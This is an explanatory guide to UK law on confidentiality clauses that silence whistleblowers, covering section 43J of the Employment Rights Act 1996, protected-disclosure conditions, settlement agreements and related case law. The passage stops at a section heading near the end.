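# UK restrictions on confidentiality clauses that silence whistleblowers

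## What do confidentiality clauses cover, and what does UK whistleblowing law protect?

A confidentiality clause is a contract term that forbids someone to reveal specified information. People usually call it a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, whether it is a whole document or one paragraph of a longer one. Employers in the United Kingdom use these clauses widely and, for the most part, lawfully. Some are void (they have no legal effect), mainly those that would stop a worker from blowing the whistle (reporting wrongdoing in the public interest) or stop people from speaking about crime, harassment or discrimination. The main whistleblowing rule has been in force in Great Britain since July 1999. Rules for universities and for victims of crime followed in 2025, and the government plans to bring two more into force in January 2027.

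Most of these rules make part of an agreement unenforceable and leave the rest in force.

### Where workers promise silence

The first promise usually comes in the employment contract, often before the worker knows anything worth keeping secret. A lawyer might write:

> You will not, during your employment or after it ends, disclose the Company's confidential information to anyone outside the Company.

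A stand-alone NDA does the same job in a separate document. Companies use one where no employment contract exists yet, for instance with a job candidate, or where a single project needs tighter terms:

> The Recipient will use the Project Information only for the Project and will show it to no one else.

Disputes and departures produce a second group of documents. In a settlement agreement a worker gives up employment claims, usually for money, after taking independent advice. A COT3 also settles claims, but the two sides reach it through Acas, the public conciliation service, and the worker need not have had independent legal advice. These are the two forms, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains in *Employment Rights Act 2025*, in which employers and workers record the end of a dispute or an agreed exit. The confidentiality clause in a settlement agreement tends to reach further than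 the one in an employment contract, because it covers the quarrel itself:

> The Employee will not disclose the terms of this Agreement or the events leading to it, except to professional advisers or as the law requires.

The words after "except" are a carve-out, which lists the disclosures that the clause does not restrict. A COT3 may have a shorter version with no carve-out, such as "The Claimant will keep the terms of this settlement confidential".

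Either document may also contain a non-disparagement clause:

> The Employee will not make any critical or derogatory statement about the Company, its officers or its products.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism whether or not the information is secret. A former employee who repeats an unflattering fact from the company's published accounts could breach it without revealing anything confidential. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on NDAs about harassment and discrimination, uses "NDA" for both confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

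Equity award agreements are less obvious places to look. An equity award is pay in the form of shares, options or share-like units, and the agreement behind it may contain a forfeiture term, which cancels or takes back the award if the worker breaks a condition:

> If the Participant breaches any duty of confidentiality owed to the Group, all unvested Units lapse immediately.

"Unvested" units are those the worker has not yet earned outright. Such a term makes speaking out financially costly rather than forbidding it. The other party to the agreement is often a parent company rather than the local employer. This matters because the main whistleblowing rule, section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, applies to agreements between a worker and "his employer".

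Last comes the leaving agreement, a loose name for whatever a company asks a departing worker to sign. It may do no more than repeat old promises:

> The Employee has returned all Company documents and will continue to observe the confidentiality terms of the employment contract.

If someone signing a confidentiality agreement also gives up legal claims in it, it is in substance a settlement agreement, whatever its title. One person can easily be party to four or five agreements with confidentiality clauses at once. A rule that voids a term in one agreement does not affect the same term in another unless the rule covers that agreement too.

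### What the secrecy is for

Much of what confidentiality clauses cover is unobjectionable. A company that has spent years developing a manufacturing process or source code loses much of that work's value if a departing engineer can take it to a competitor. Hospitals, banks and payroll departments owe confidentiality to the patients, customers and colleagues whose personal data they hold, and can meet that duty only if their staff keep the data confidential too. In their consultation paper, UK government ministers acknowledged that employers often use NDAs legitimately to protect sensitive business information, and they left trade secrets outside the proposed reform. They also acknowledged that workers sometimes want confidentiality for themselves. For example, someone who has settled a harassment claim may prefer that their next employer never hears of it.

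A single confidentiality clause can cover both legitimate business secrets and evidence of wrongdoing. For example, a promise never to disclose "any information about the Company" protects the customer list, but on its face it also covers evidence of fraud.

### Void, unenforced or improper

Lawyers and journalists often call a clause "unlawful" or "unenforceable" without saying which of several quite different things they mean.

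A void clause has no legal effect from the start, and no one needs to ask a court to strike it out. Section 43J makes a provision void only "in so far as" it purports to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so the promise about "any information" above would not prevent a qualifying report of fraud but would still require the worker to keep the customer list confidential. Writing a void clause is not in itself an offence. The void wording also stays in the contract, and a worker who reads it without a lawyer may be unable to tell which part is void.

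In other cases the clause is valid but a court declines to enforce it. Judges have long held that the public interest in disclosure may override a duty of confidence. Whether this public interest defence succeeds depends on how a judge views the particular disclosure, and the worker may not find out until after speaking out and facing a claim. Workers are more secure when the clause is void, at least where the facts plainly fit the statute.

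A confidentiality clause may also be drafted or used in a way that breaches a professional rule. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) disciplines solicitors in England and Wales. *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026) reports that the SRA's chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said in November 2026 that improper use of NDAs falls "below the standards we expect of the profession". Any sanction falls on the solicitor, and the clause may still bind the worker. The article also quotes Georgina Calvert-Lee, an employment barrister who still sees "over-reaching NDAs" in settlement agreements.

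### What makes a disclosure protected

Section 43J covers only "protected disclosures". A worker has to satisfy every element of the definition in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*.

To be protected, a worker must disclose information, such as "management told the regulator that it ran a test which it never ran". That statement conveys facts that could show wrongdoing, whereas "management is reckless" is an opinion.

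In the worker's reasonable belief, that information must tend to show at least one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. Until this year there were six:

- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these.

Sexual harassment joined the list on 6 April 2026. Before then, a worker had to fit a report of it under another heading, such as danger to health and safety, according to the UK government factsheet *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The wrongdoing may be past, present or likely in the future. It may also have happened abroad, under foreign law, so a breach of American law in an American office can count.

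The belief must be reasonable but need not be correct. The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, a condition Parliament added in June 2013. According to the UK government factsheet, this generally means that the wrongdoing affects people other than the worker, though a tribunal may also consider its nature and impact and who was responsible.

Even a disclosure that meets these conditions does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it, as a civil servant might by revealing official secrets. A disclosure of legally privileged information also does not qualify if the worker received the information when someone sought legal advice, as a secretary in a law firm might.

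Finally, the recipient must be eligible, and the conditions get stricter the further the disclosure goes beyond the employer. The worker can always go to the employer or another person responsible for the matter, and can tell a lawyer anything while getting legal advice. Staff of bodies whose members are appointed by a minister can also tell a minister. A worker can go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that the government has named for particular subjects, only if they reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's subjects and that the information and any allegation are substantially true.

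Disclosure to anyone else, a journalist for example, is harder to bring within the definition. The worker must believe the information substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. One of three further conditions must also hold:

- the worker reasonably expects to suffer a detriment (unfavourable treatment, such as withheld pay) for telling the employer or a prescribed person;
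- no prescribed person exists for the matter, and the worker reasonably expects the employer to hide or destroy evidence;
- the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

To decide whether a disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal must consider factors including who received the information, how serious the failure is, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else. If the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature", the worker does not have to meet the three further conditions but must still meet the other requirements.

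An AI safety concern that falls outside the listed kinds of wrongdoing does not qualify, however serious it is. Suppose a researcher thinks that a company is building systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. Reporting this is not reporting a crime, and it is not reporting a broken legal obligation unless some law or contract required more caution. Publishing a voluntary safety policy does not by itself create a legal obligation. The researcher could try to rely on danger to health or safety, which might succeed with specific evidence of likely harm to people but looks much weaker with only a general forecast. The route for exceptionally serious failures does not help, because it widens the choice of recipient only for disclosures that already qualify. Concealment of an alarming test result counts only if the result itself tends to show something else on the list.

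A worker who makes a protected disclosure has a right not to suffer detriment for it, and an employee has a right not to be unfairly dismissed for it. Both rights apply whether or not the worker signed an NDA.

In Northern Ireland, Article 67J of *The Employment Rights (Northern Ireland) Order 1996* makes clauses void in the same words as section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, and the tests for a protected disclosure are nearly identical. The visible difference is sexual harassment, which was not on Northern Ireland's list of reportable wrongdoing in April 2024 and was added in April 2026 only to the Act. Workers in Northern Ireland therefore still have to present a report of sexual harassment under one of the older categories.

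### Who counts as a worker

In employment law generally, a "worker" is an employee, or someone who contracts to do work personally for a party that is not their client or customer. Section 43K of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* widens this definition for Part IVA to include agency staff whose terms are set in practice by the agency or by the business they work for, some people who work off the premises, various health service contractors, and trainees on work experience. It does not include students whose own university provides the training as part of its course. A separate provision covers police officers.

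For agency staff, "employer" also includes whoever substantially sets the terms of the work. A technology company that sets an agency engineer's terms can therefore be that engineer's employer for whistleblowing purposes, even though the agency pays the wages.

Former workers can be covered too. Section 43K refers to a person who "works or worked", and the general definition also includes people whose employment has ended, so someone who resigns in March and goes to a regulator in June does not lose protection just because they left. The law usually does not cover self-employed consultants who have the company as one of several clients, or investors, customers and outside researchers with no contract to work for the company.

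The wider definition of "worker" applies only to whistleblowing. The new rule on harassment and discrimination will initially use the ordinary definition, and ministers asked in *Make Work Pay* whether to extend it later to agency workers and the self-employed.

### The statutes in December 2026

A bill becomes an Act on Royal Assent, but its sections may come into force much later. The Employment Rights Act 2025 received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, according to the law firm Stone King, and the Victims and Courts Act 2026 received it on 29 April 2026, according to *Victims and Courts Act 2026* by the law firm BDBF. The NDA rules in both Acts are not yet in force. On 24 November 2026 the government announced that both sets of rules would start in January (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*, 2026).

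Neither rule covers the whole UK. The harassment rule will not apply in Northern Ireland, where employment law is devolved. The crime-victim rule now in force applies only in England and Wales, according to the UK government's guidance, *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* (2025).

| Rule | Date | Where | Who can rely on it, and in which agreements | What they may say | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
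| *Employment Rights Act 1996*, section 43J | In force 2 July 1999 | England, Wales, Scotland | Workers in the wide sense; any agreement with their employer | Protected disclosures | Yes |
| *The Employment Rights (Northern Ireland) Order 1996*, Article 67J | Added by a 1998 Order | Northern Ireland | Workers in a similarly wide sense; any agreement with their employer | Protected disclosures under the Order | Yes |
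| Higher Education and Research Act 2017, Part A1 | In force 1 August 2025 | England | Staff, students, members and visiting speakers; NDAs with a higher education provider | Complaints of sexual abuse, sexual misconduct, harassment or bullying | Yes |
| Victims and Prisoners Act 2024, section 17 | In force 1 October 2025 | England and Wales | Victims and direct witnesses of crime; NDAs made on or after that date | Information about the crime, to specified bodies and for specified purposes | Yes, until its replacement starts |
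| Victims and Courts Act 2026 | Royal Assent 29 April 2026 | Replaces section 17, an England and Wales rule | Victims and direct witnesses of crime; NDAs that would silence them | Information about the criminal conduct, to anyone and for any purpose | No; due January 2027 |
| Employment Rights Act 2025, section 24 (new section 202A of the 1996 Act) | Royal Assent 18 December 2025 | England, Wales, Scotland | Workers in the ordinary sense; new agreements with their employer, unless "excepted" under regulations | Relevant harassment or discrimination, and the employer's response | No; due January 2027 |

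## When does section 43J make a confidentiality clause void?

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes a contract term void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure by the worker. The rule applies to "any agreement between a worker and his employer ...". Courts have rarely had to interpret the section. *Gagging Clauses For Whistleblowers* (Laddie, 2013), a barrister's commentary on an NHS dispute, reported that no court had tested it. The Court of Appeal discussed it in December 2025 but decided the case on a different point.

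### What Parliament wanted to stop

Employees owed their employers a duty of confidentiality long before 1998, whether or not the contract mentioned one, and breaking it could justify dismissal. At that time, the public interest defence might persuade a judge not to stop an employee from revealing an employer's regulatory failings, but it did not protect the employee from dismissal or other reprisals at work (Pyper, *Whistleblowing and gagging clauses*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2016).

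A run of disasters and frauds persuaded Parliament that this was not enough. In May 1998, Lord Borrie, who took the Public Interest Disclosure Bill through the House of Lords, listed several of them, including the Zeebrugge ferry sinking, the Clapham rail crash, the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion and the collapse of the bank BCCI (Hansard, 1998). Official reports had found that staff knew of the risks but were too scared to raise them, or raised them in the wrong way or with the wrong person.

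Most speakers in these debates talked about fear of dismissal, and contracts were a smaller concern. But Tony Wright, an MP who introduced a forerunner Bill in 1995, told the Commons that it could not be right "to impose gagging clauses in contracts to prevent people from speaking out" (Hansard). Don Touhig, whose 1996 Bill also failed, was anxious to reassure employers and promised that it would not "blow a hole in the duty of confidentiality" (Hansard, 1996). Section 43J reflects both concerns, since it overrides a promise of silence only where the promise would stop a protected disclosure.

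The Lords mentioned section 43J only once when they examined the Bill in committee on 5 June 1998 (Hansard, 1998). Lord Wedderburn wanted an amendment to protect workers whose employers punished them for trying or intending to make a disclosure. Lord Haskel, for the government, opposed it and mentioned in passing that section 43J was already there "to prevent employers placing 'gagging' restraints on employees". This supports reading the section as aimed at anything that works as a gag, but it is weak evidence for the meaning of any particular word, because it was one sentence in reply to an amendment about something else.

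### The words of the section

Section 43J is headed "Contractual duties of confidentiality", but it covers "any provision", so it can void a term whatever the contract calls it, including a non-disparagement clause or a promise to get permission before speaking to outsiders. The section does not cover the duty of confidence that judges impose without any contract. Lord Haskel expected workers to be safe there as well, because courts apply a public interest test to that duty, and a disclosure that met the Bill's conditions would probably pass it.

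The agreement does not have to be an employment contract. Stand-alone NDAs, settlement agreements and COT3s all count, even if the dispute being settled did not concern whistleblowing. Brightmine's 1999 commentary, *The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, gives the example of an employer that dismisses an employee for reporting wrongdoing and then settles the claim. A secrecy clause in the settlement cannot stop the employee from taking the same information to a regulator. Section 43J also mentions agreements to drop legal proceedings, but employers can still settle claims over past disclosures, according to the law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly February 2026*.

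Section 43J applies only if the other party is the employer, so it doesn't cover a secrecy promise to a client or an investor. Whether a US parent company can be the "employer" is a difficult question. The section also doesn't cover secrecy terms in settlements between hospitals and patients. Andrew Scott, in a comment beneath Laddie's article, mentioned that a public inquiry in Northern Ireland into the deaths of children in hospital had drawn attention to such terms in medical negligence settlements.

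It is less certain whether section 43J covers an NDA signed before the job begins. A job candidate is not yet a worker, but once hired, they have an agreement with their employer. The section's purpose favours covering such NDAs, since employers could otherwise avoid the rule by asking for a signature the day before work starts. *Time to reform gagging clauses*, by the whistleblowing charity Protect, proposes new wording that would remove the doubt by expressly covering agreements made "before, during or after employment".

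Because section 43J relies on the definition of a "protected disclosure", its reach changes whenever Parliament changes that definition. In 1999 a worker had to act in good faith, except when getting legal advice. Parliament dropped that condition in 2013, and a tribunal can now only reduce the worker's compensation, by up to 25%, for bad faith. A confidentiality clause therefore no longer binds a worker merely because the worker acts out of spite. Parliament narrowed the section the same year by adding a public interest condition. As Pyper explains, workers had been winning protection for complaints about breaches of their own employment contracts. Adding sexual harassment to the definition in April 2026 should have widened the section again, even for NDAs signed years earlier, because it applies to any protected disclosure, whenever the worker signed.

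Laddie had the most trouble with the phrase "purports to preclude". It could cover an ordinary promise not to talk about one's employment, or only a clause that names the kinds of wrongdoing the worker may not report. On the second reading, employers would benefit from vague wording, because a ban on reporting fraud would be void but a ban on reporting anything at all would not. It is hard to believe that Parliament intended that.

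The Court of Appeal adopted the broader reading in *Daniel Rogerson v Erhard-Jensen Ontological/Phenomenological Initiative Limited* (2025). Rogerson had worked at Werner Erhard's London home and had signed a confidentiality and consulting agreement with a charity registered in Singapore. After resigning in 2019, he alleged that Erhard had regularly abused staff verbally and physically. The allegations are denied, and the charity says Rogerson made them in the hope of financial gain. In July 2021, the charity began an arbitration against him in Singapore for breach of the agreement. It claimed £50,000 in liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance) and sought an order to stop him from contacting its past and present staff. Rogerson complained to an employment tribunal that the arbitration was a detriment for whistleblowing.

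Lady Justice Andrews wrote, and the other two judges agreed, that section 43J would catch a confidentiality clause "to the extent that it could be used" to stop a protected disclosure. On that approach, the section applies even to a clause that doesn't mention wrongdoing, if an employer could use it against a whistleblower. The judgment also confirms that such a clause is only partly void, so an employer might still enforce it to protect trade secrets.

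### One NDA and four disclosures

Suppose that an engineer at a chemical plant in England has signed this clause:

> The Employee will not disclose any information about the Company or its business to any person.

While checking sensors, the engineer finds that the plant has been releasing more solvent into a river than its permit allows, and that the company has been under-reporting the releases to the Environment Agency. The agency is a prescribed person for matters that include pollution. The engineer also knows the formula for a valuable coating, which is unrelated to the releases.

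| What the engineer does | Is it a protected disclosure? | Does the clause forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the readings to the plant manager | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes that they tend to show a breach of the permit or environmental damage, and that reporting them is in the public interest. The manager may already know. | No, void to that extent |
| Sends the readings to the Environment Agency | Yes, if the engineer also reasonably believes that they are substantially true and that the matter falls within the agency's subjects. There is no need to tell the company first. | No, void to that extent |
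| Gives the readings to a journalist | Only if the engineer meets the stricter conditions for wider disclosure | Depends on the circumstances |
| Gives the coating formula to a competitor | No, because it shows no wrongdoing | Yes, fully valid |

If the engineer calls a newspaper on the day of the discovery, having told nobody else and with no reason to fear reprisals, the disclosure is probably not protected. Fear that the company will destroy evidence does not change this, because that condition applies only where no prescribed person exists. The clause remains valid against the engineer unless the failure is exceptionally serious and the engineer meets the other conditions for disclosing such failures. A court might still refuse to enforce the clause on public interest grounds.

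Now suppose the engineer tells the manager, waits two months and sees the releases continue. The engineer has already told the employer substantially the same thing. If they also reasonably believe the information to be substantially true, take no money for it and act reasonably, the clause is void so far as it would prevent the same conversation with the journalist. A lawyer could not tell in advance from the contract alone whether the clause was void.

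Tribunals have sometimes accepted disclosure to the press. Pyper describes a 2001 case in which Kay, the manager of a hospital ward for elderly people, had complained internally about a shortage of beds and learned that there were no resources. Kay then wrote a satirical open letter to the Prime Minister for the local paper, and the NHS trust gave Kay a final written warning. Kay won, partly because the public concern was serious and because, after the earlier complaints, Kay could not reasonably expect the trust to act.

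An engineer who sent the Environment Agency the coating formula along with the readings would take a needless risk if the formula didn't help show the wrongdoing, because the clause would still protect it.

### Does a financial penalty "preclude" a disclosure?

In ordinary English, to preclude something is to rule it out, so section 43J can be read narrowly as voiding bans on speaking but not penalties for it. A worker who stands to lose £20,000 by speaking can still speak. The structure of the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which added the section to the 1996 Act, gives this reading some support, because it deals with punishment separately, through the right not to suffer detriment. Parliament also had a more explicit model in Touhig's 1996 Bill, which he had told MPs would stop anyone from being "penalised" for making, or proposing to make, a protected disclosure.

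The case for a wider reading starts from the fact that a contract cannot physically stop anyone from talking. If a worker breaks a promise of silence, the employer can ask a court for an injunction (an order not to speak) or for money. A rule that blocked only the injunction would still let employers make workers pay for whistleblowing, which is an odd result for a provision against gags.

The Court of Appeal took the wider view, at least on damages. Lady Justice Andrews said that section 43J would cover a clause to the extent that an employer could use it to obtain "a remedy in damages" for a protected disclosure. She added that courts in England and Wales would not enforce a Singapore award based on such a clause, even though Singapore law governed the agreement. She wrote that a disclosure could not be called "protected" in "any meaningful sense" if it left the whistleblower open to civil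 proceedings.

Another court could depart from these remarks. The appeal was about whether the charity had immunity for starting the arbitration, under a rule that protects people from being sued over what they say in legal proceedings. The judges could have rejected immunity without deciding exactly what section 43J covers. They also had to assume that Rogerson's disclosures were protected. But the discussion of section 43J was among their reasons for rejecting immunity, and no reported decision appears to go the other way. An employer that sued a worker for damages over a protected disclosure would now have a poor case, and suing could give the worker a claim for detriment.

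Repayment terms should usually fail for the same reason. Gary Walker, a former chief executive of an NHS trust in Lincolnshire, settled a whistleblowing claim and agreed to a confidentiality clause. In 2013 he spoke publicly about patient safety and his dismissal, and the trust's lawyers threatened to recover everything it had paid him, reportedly about £500,000. Laddie thought an employer in this position was unlikely to recover any of its money if it had paid a single sum for both the worker's silence and the settlement of the worker's legal claims. A court would hold the confidentiality clause void and treat the money as payment for settling the claims.

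An employer could instead attach a separate sum to confidentiality. The sum would have to be large enough to deter the worker but not out of proportion to the harm a breach might cause, because courts do not enforce penalty clauses. In a comment beneath Laddie's article, a reader signing as "DP" argued that even a well-judged sum would not help. The clause is void so far as it covers protected disclosures, DP reasoned, so a worker who makes one has not breached it and nothing triggers repayment. That seems right wherever repayment depends on a breach. The law firm Howard Kennedy, in *NDAs and whistleblowing*, advises employers that terms requiring repayment for breach of confidentiality are "unenforceable in many cases".

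It is harder to apply section 43J to a term under which the worker promises nothing:

> The final instalment is payable on 1 June if the Employee has made no public statement about the Company before that date.

A forfeiture term in an equity award can work in the same way. The worker breaks no promise by speaking, so the employer keeps the money without needing to sue. The Court of Appeal's remark about damages does not quite cover this. The judgment also refers to provisions that have "the effect of precluding" a protected disclosure, and losing a large enough sum might have that effect. But whether the term was void would then depend on how much money was at stake and how badly the worker needed it, which is an awkward test. A worker would do better to argue that this term and a damages clause both make the worker lose money for the same disclosure, and that an employer should not escape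 section 43J by redrafting a promise as a condition. No reported decision appears to settle the point.

A worker who lost that argument could still claim that the employer subjected them to a detriment by withholding the money because of the disclosure. Brightmine lists the deliberate denial of benefits as an example of detriment. The claim is against the employer and requires an act or a deliberate failure to act. If the award lapsed automatically, the employer might argue that there was neither.

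The Republic of Ireland's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* uses wider wording. Section 23 makes a provision void in so far as it purports "to prohibit or restrict the making of protected disclosures". A term that makes a person lose money for speaking restricts disclosure even if it does not prohibit it, so the Irish wording fits the instalment clause much better. It also applies to "an agreement", without requiring that the other party be the employer. British judges cannot read this wording into section 43J. An employer might even cite it to argue that Westminster would have written "restrict" if it had meant to cover restrictions, although an Irish Act of 2014 is weak evidence of what Westminster meant in 1998. Protect's proposed rewording of section 43J would not settle whether the section covers terms that restrict disclosure without prohibiting it, because it keeps the word "preclude".

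### Criticism, notice and warranties

Section 43J makes a non-disparagement clause void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure, and almost every protected disclosure criticises someone. The clause can still forbid criticism that conveys no information about wrongdoing. In a judge's example that Pyper quotes, saying that nobody has cleaned the hospital wards for two weeks conveys information, but saying that the hospital breaks health and safety rules does not. A nurse bound by such a clause is therefore safer describing the wards than criticising the management in general terms. If the nurse posts the description online, it must also meet the conditions for disclosure to the public to be protected.

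Some contracts try to control the order in which a worker tells people:

> The Employee will report any concern to the Legal Department and allow 28 days for a response before contacting any outside body.

The clause is probably void as far as prescribed persons are concerned, although the employer could argue that it only delays disclosure. The Brightmine commentary confirms that a worker may go straight to a prescribed person without raising the matter internally. A report to the Environment Agency on the first day would therefore be a protected disclosure, and the clause forbids it. Touhig's 1996 Bill would have made internal reporting a condition of protection. The 1998 Act encourages internal reporting but does not require it in every case, and an employer should not be able to restore the stricter rule by contract.

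A clause requiring workers to tell their employer first is more likely to be enforceable against a worker who wants to speak to a journalist, because telling the employer first is often what makes that disclosure protected. Even then, the clause should be void if the worker reasonably expects reprisals and meets the other conditions. It is even less clear that section 43J voids a duty merely to notify the employer when contacting a regulator. Such a duty deprives the worker of anonymity but forbids no disclosure, so it looks more like a restriction in the Irish sense than something that "precludes" disclosure.

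A settlement agreement may also ask the worker to confirm that there is nothing to report:

> The Employee warrants that they have made no protected disclosure and know of no circumstances that could give rise to one.

A worker may be asked to warrant, or promise as true, that they have made no protected disclosure and know of no wrongdoing. This warranty concerns the past and does not forbid later disclosures, so on its face section 43J does not affect it. But a worker who has already gone to a regulator must refuse to sign, reveal the report or make a false statement. If the employer later found out and claimed damages, the worker could argue that the claim really penalised a protected disclosure, and the employer would reply that it was complaining about the false statement. If a worker signs and later reports wrongdoing that they knew about at the time, the employer could also argue that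 the worker never believed the report. No reported decision appears to deal with such a warranty under section 43J.

A clause might also forbid a worker to discuss disclosures already made. Laddie thought that section 43J voids such a clause, but DP objected that the section protects making a disclosure, not talking about an earlier one. The objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems, because giving a new recipient the same information can be a fresh protected disclosure, and so can telling people what they already know. A worker can therefore rely on section 43J when repeating the information to a regulator, but probably not when telling a friend.

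### What the section leaves to the worker

Section 43J sets no penalty for using a void clause and gives workers no compensation merely because an employer asked them to sign one. It also does not require the clause to include an exception for protected disclosures, so an employer can present the engineer's blanket clause to every new recruit without mentioning whistleblowing.

According to Protect, 48% of respondents to a government consultation in March and April 2019 had seen a clause worded to obscure the right to make a protected disclosure or to overstate what was confidential. People who have had trouble with NDAs are more likely to answer such a consultation, so the figure is not an estimate of how common these clauses are. Some 83% of respondents agreed that confidentiality clauses should clearly state which disclosures they do not prohibit. Protect wants any settlement involving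 whistleblowing to state plainly that the worker may still take the concern further, and to include a certificate from an independent legal adviser who has explained the clause.

Another gap is that a worker who believes a void clause is binding and stays silent will usually have no claim. A threat to sue can be a detriment, and the charity in Rogerson's case accepted that its lawyers' letters could give rise to a claim, but the right to claim belongs to a worker who "has made" a protected disclosure. Lord Wedderburn's amendments would have extended it to workers who had attempted or intended one, but he withdrew them after the government objected.

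Anyone who speaks out has to predict what a tribunal will later decide. MPs raised this problem in 1996. Michael Stern pointed out that a court would rule on the public interest only after the company had been damaged, and Anthony Coombs worried that well-meaning employees would misjudge the rules and harm themselves. In the Lords two years later, Lord McCarthy asked how an average worker could know that a matter was "exceptionally serious". Lord Haskel promised guidance, which later treated exceptional seriousness as a question of fact, so a reasonable belief would not be enough. Brightmine argued instead that tribunals should judge the seriousness of the failure on what the worker knew at the time.

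A worker who wrongly believes a disclosure is protected may breach a valid confidentiality clause, and it can take years to find out. Rogerson resigned in 2019 and began his tribunal claim in November 2021. When the Court of Appeal restored his complaint about the arbitration in December 2025, the tribunal had still not decided whether his disclosures were protected.

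## Can a settlement agreement end a whistleblower's legal claims?

Yes, provided the parties follow the right procedure. A worker who has suffered a detriment for whistleblowing can give up the claim for compensation. The same worker cannot give up the freedom to make protected disclosures, because section 43J voids any such promise to an employer. It is easy to confuse the two, since one document usually deals with both, often in neighbouring paragraphs:

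> The Employee accepts the Payment in full and final settlement of all claims for detriment under section 47B of the Employment Rights Act 1996. The Employee will not discuss the events leading to this Agreement with anyone.

Section 47B gives workers the right not to suffer detriment for making a protected disclosure. A settlement agreement can end a claim under that section over, for example, a bonus that the employer withheld. The agreement does not prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure about the same events the next day, but doing so will not revive the claim.

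### What section 203 requires

Workers generally cannot sign away their statutory rights. Section 203 of the 1996 Act voids any term in an agreement, "whether a contract of employment or not", that purports to exclude or limit any provision of the Act, or to stop a person from bringing tribunal proceedings under it. Unlike section 43J, it does not expressly require the other party to be the employer. The section is in force in England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has its own legislation.

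An employer cannot use an employment contract to limit in advance what it might have to pay a whistleblower. Vladislav Zabelin was chief investment officer of a drinks group and worked for its UK company. In June 2020 he complained that the group was using the pandemic as an excuse to cut pay and was intimidating staff into accepting the cuts. The majority shareholder fired him by telephone three days later. A tribunal awarded him more than £1.6 million, but the company argued that his contract limited him to £270,000 after tax. Although it accepted that the contract could not bind the tribunal, it said it would be just to award no more because Zabelin, a trained lawyer with his own lawyers, had freely negotiated the limit.

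The appeal went to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law from employment tribunals. In *SPI Spirits (UK) Limited & Anor v Vladislav Zabelin* (2023), the judge doubted that the contract contained any such limit. If it did, section 203 made it void, and the company could not get the same result by calling the limit a matter of fairness, regardless of Zabelin's bargaining power.

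Parliament made an exception for settlements, because employers would have little reason to pay for a promise not to sue if the promise were always void. A settlement agreement can end a claim under the 1996 Act if it meets these conditions:

- the agreement is in writing;
- it relates to "the particular proceedings";
- the worker has had independent advice on its terms and effect, especially on the ability to bring a tribunal claim;
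- the adviser has insurance or a professional indemnity;
- the agreement identifies the adviser;
- the agreement states that it meets the statutory conditions.

The adviser can be a lawyer, or a trade union official or advice centre worker whose organisation has certified them as competent. The adviser cannot be acting for the employer or an associated company in the matter. Section 203 does not require the settlement sum to be fair or the worker to follow the advice.

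None of these conditions applies to a COT3, which need not relate to particular proceedings. A COT3 only requires that an Acas conciliation officer "has taken action" under the conciliation legislation.

### Naming the claim

David Hinton, a principal lecturer, took early retirement from the University of East London in July 2003. He had reported alleged procedural and financial irregularities between 1999 and 2001, and his advisers had told the university that he might claim for whistleblowing detriment. He then signed an agreement to settle "all claims", followed by a list of 11 kinds of claim. The list included types of discrimination irrelevant to his case but left out whistleblowing. Three months later he brought a whistleblowing claim.

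In *Hinton v University of East London* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that section 203 voided a waiver of "all claims" as far as it covered a whistleblowing claim, because the agreement did not relate to "the particular proceedings". The judges agreed that the wording was wide enough to cover the claim under ordinary contract law. Lady Justice Smith said the section was meant to protect people from signing away rights without properly understanding what they were doing. An agreement must therefore identify each claim, either by a general description such as "unfair dismissal" or by the section of the Act. She did not think naming the Act alone was enough, because so many different rights arise under it.

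Hinton won because the agreement's list of claims left out section 47B, a drafting error that any competent lawyer can now avoid. Smith thought it bad practice to use a standard form listing every employment right, but her test does not invalidate such a form. The worker therefore relies mainly on the adviser for protection, who has to explain what the entry on whistleblowing means.

### Claims that do not yet exist

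For years it was unclear whether a settlement agreement could cover events that had not happened yet. Charles Bathgate, a ship's officer, took voluntary redundancy in January 2017 under a settlement agreement that promised him an additional payment in June. According to the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Charles Bathgate v TECHNIP UK Limited & others* (2023), a separate collective agreement restricted the payment to people under 61. Bathgate was 61, and nobody told him until June that he would not receive it. He claimed age discrimination, which the settlement agreement listed among the claims he had given up.

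Bathgate won on this point in the Employment Appeal Tribunal. Lord Summers ruled that the words "the particular complaint" in the Equality Act 2010 could not describe a complaint that might or might not arise later. He saw no difference in principle between waiving all claims and waiving a long list of claims by section number, because the list gave the worker no more protection.

The Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, reversed that ruling in 2023. Lord Malcolm held that a settlement agreement can cover future claims if it clearly identifies the types of claim and its words plainly extend to them. He pointed out that a COT3 could already settle future claims, and found it hard to see why an agreement made with independent advice should not do the same. The Employment Appeal Tribunal took the same approach in England in *Clifford v IBM UK Ltd* (2024), where the employee was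 still employed by IBM nine years after signing.

Neither case concerned whistleblowing. However, the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Settling future employment claims* (2024) notes that the Equality Act's conditions for a settlement are almost the same as those in section 203. Tribunals will therefore probably apply the ruling to whistleblowing claims too. There may still be limits on what a settlement can waive. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom*, a briefing on *Clifford*, reports that the employment tribunal in that case thought a waiver of claims over future sexual harassment would be contrary to public policy. The appeal judge did not comment on this.

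### New retaliation for an old disclosure

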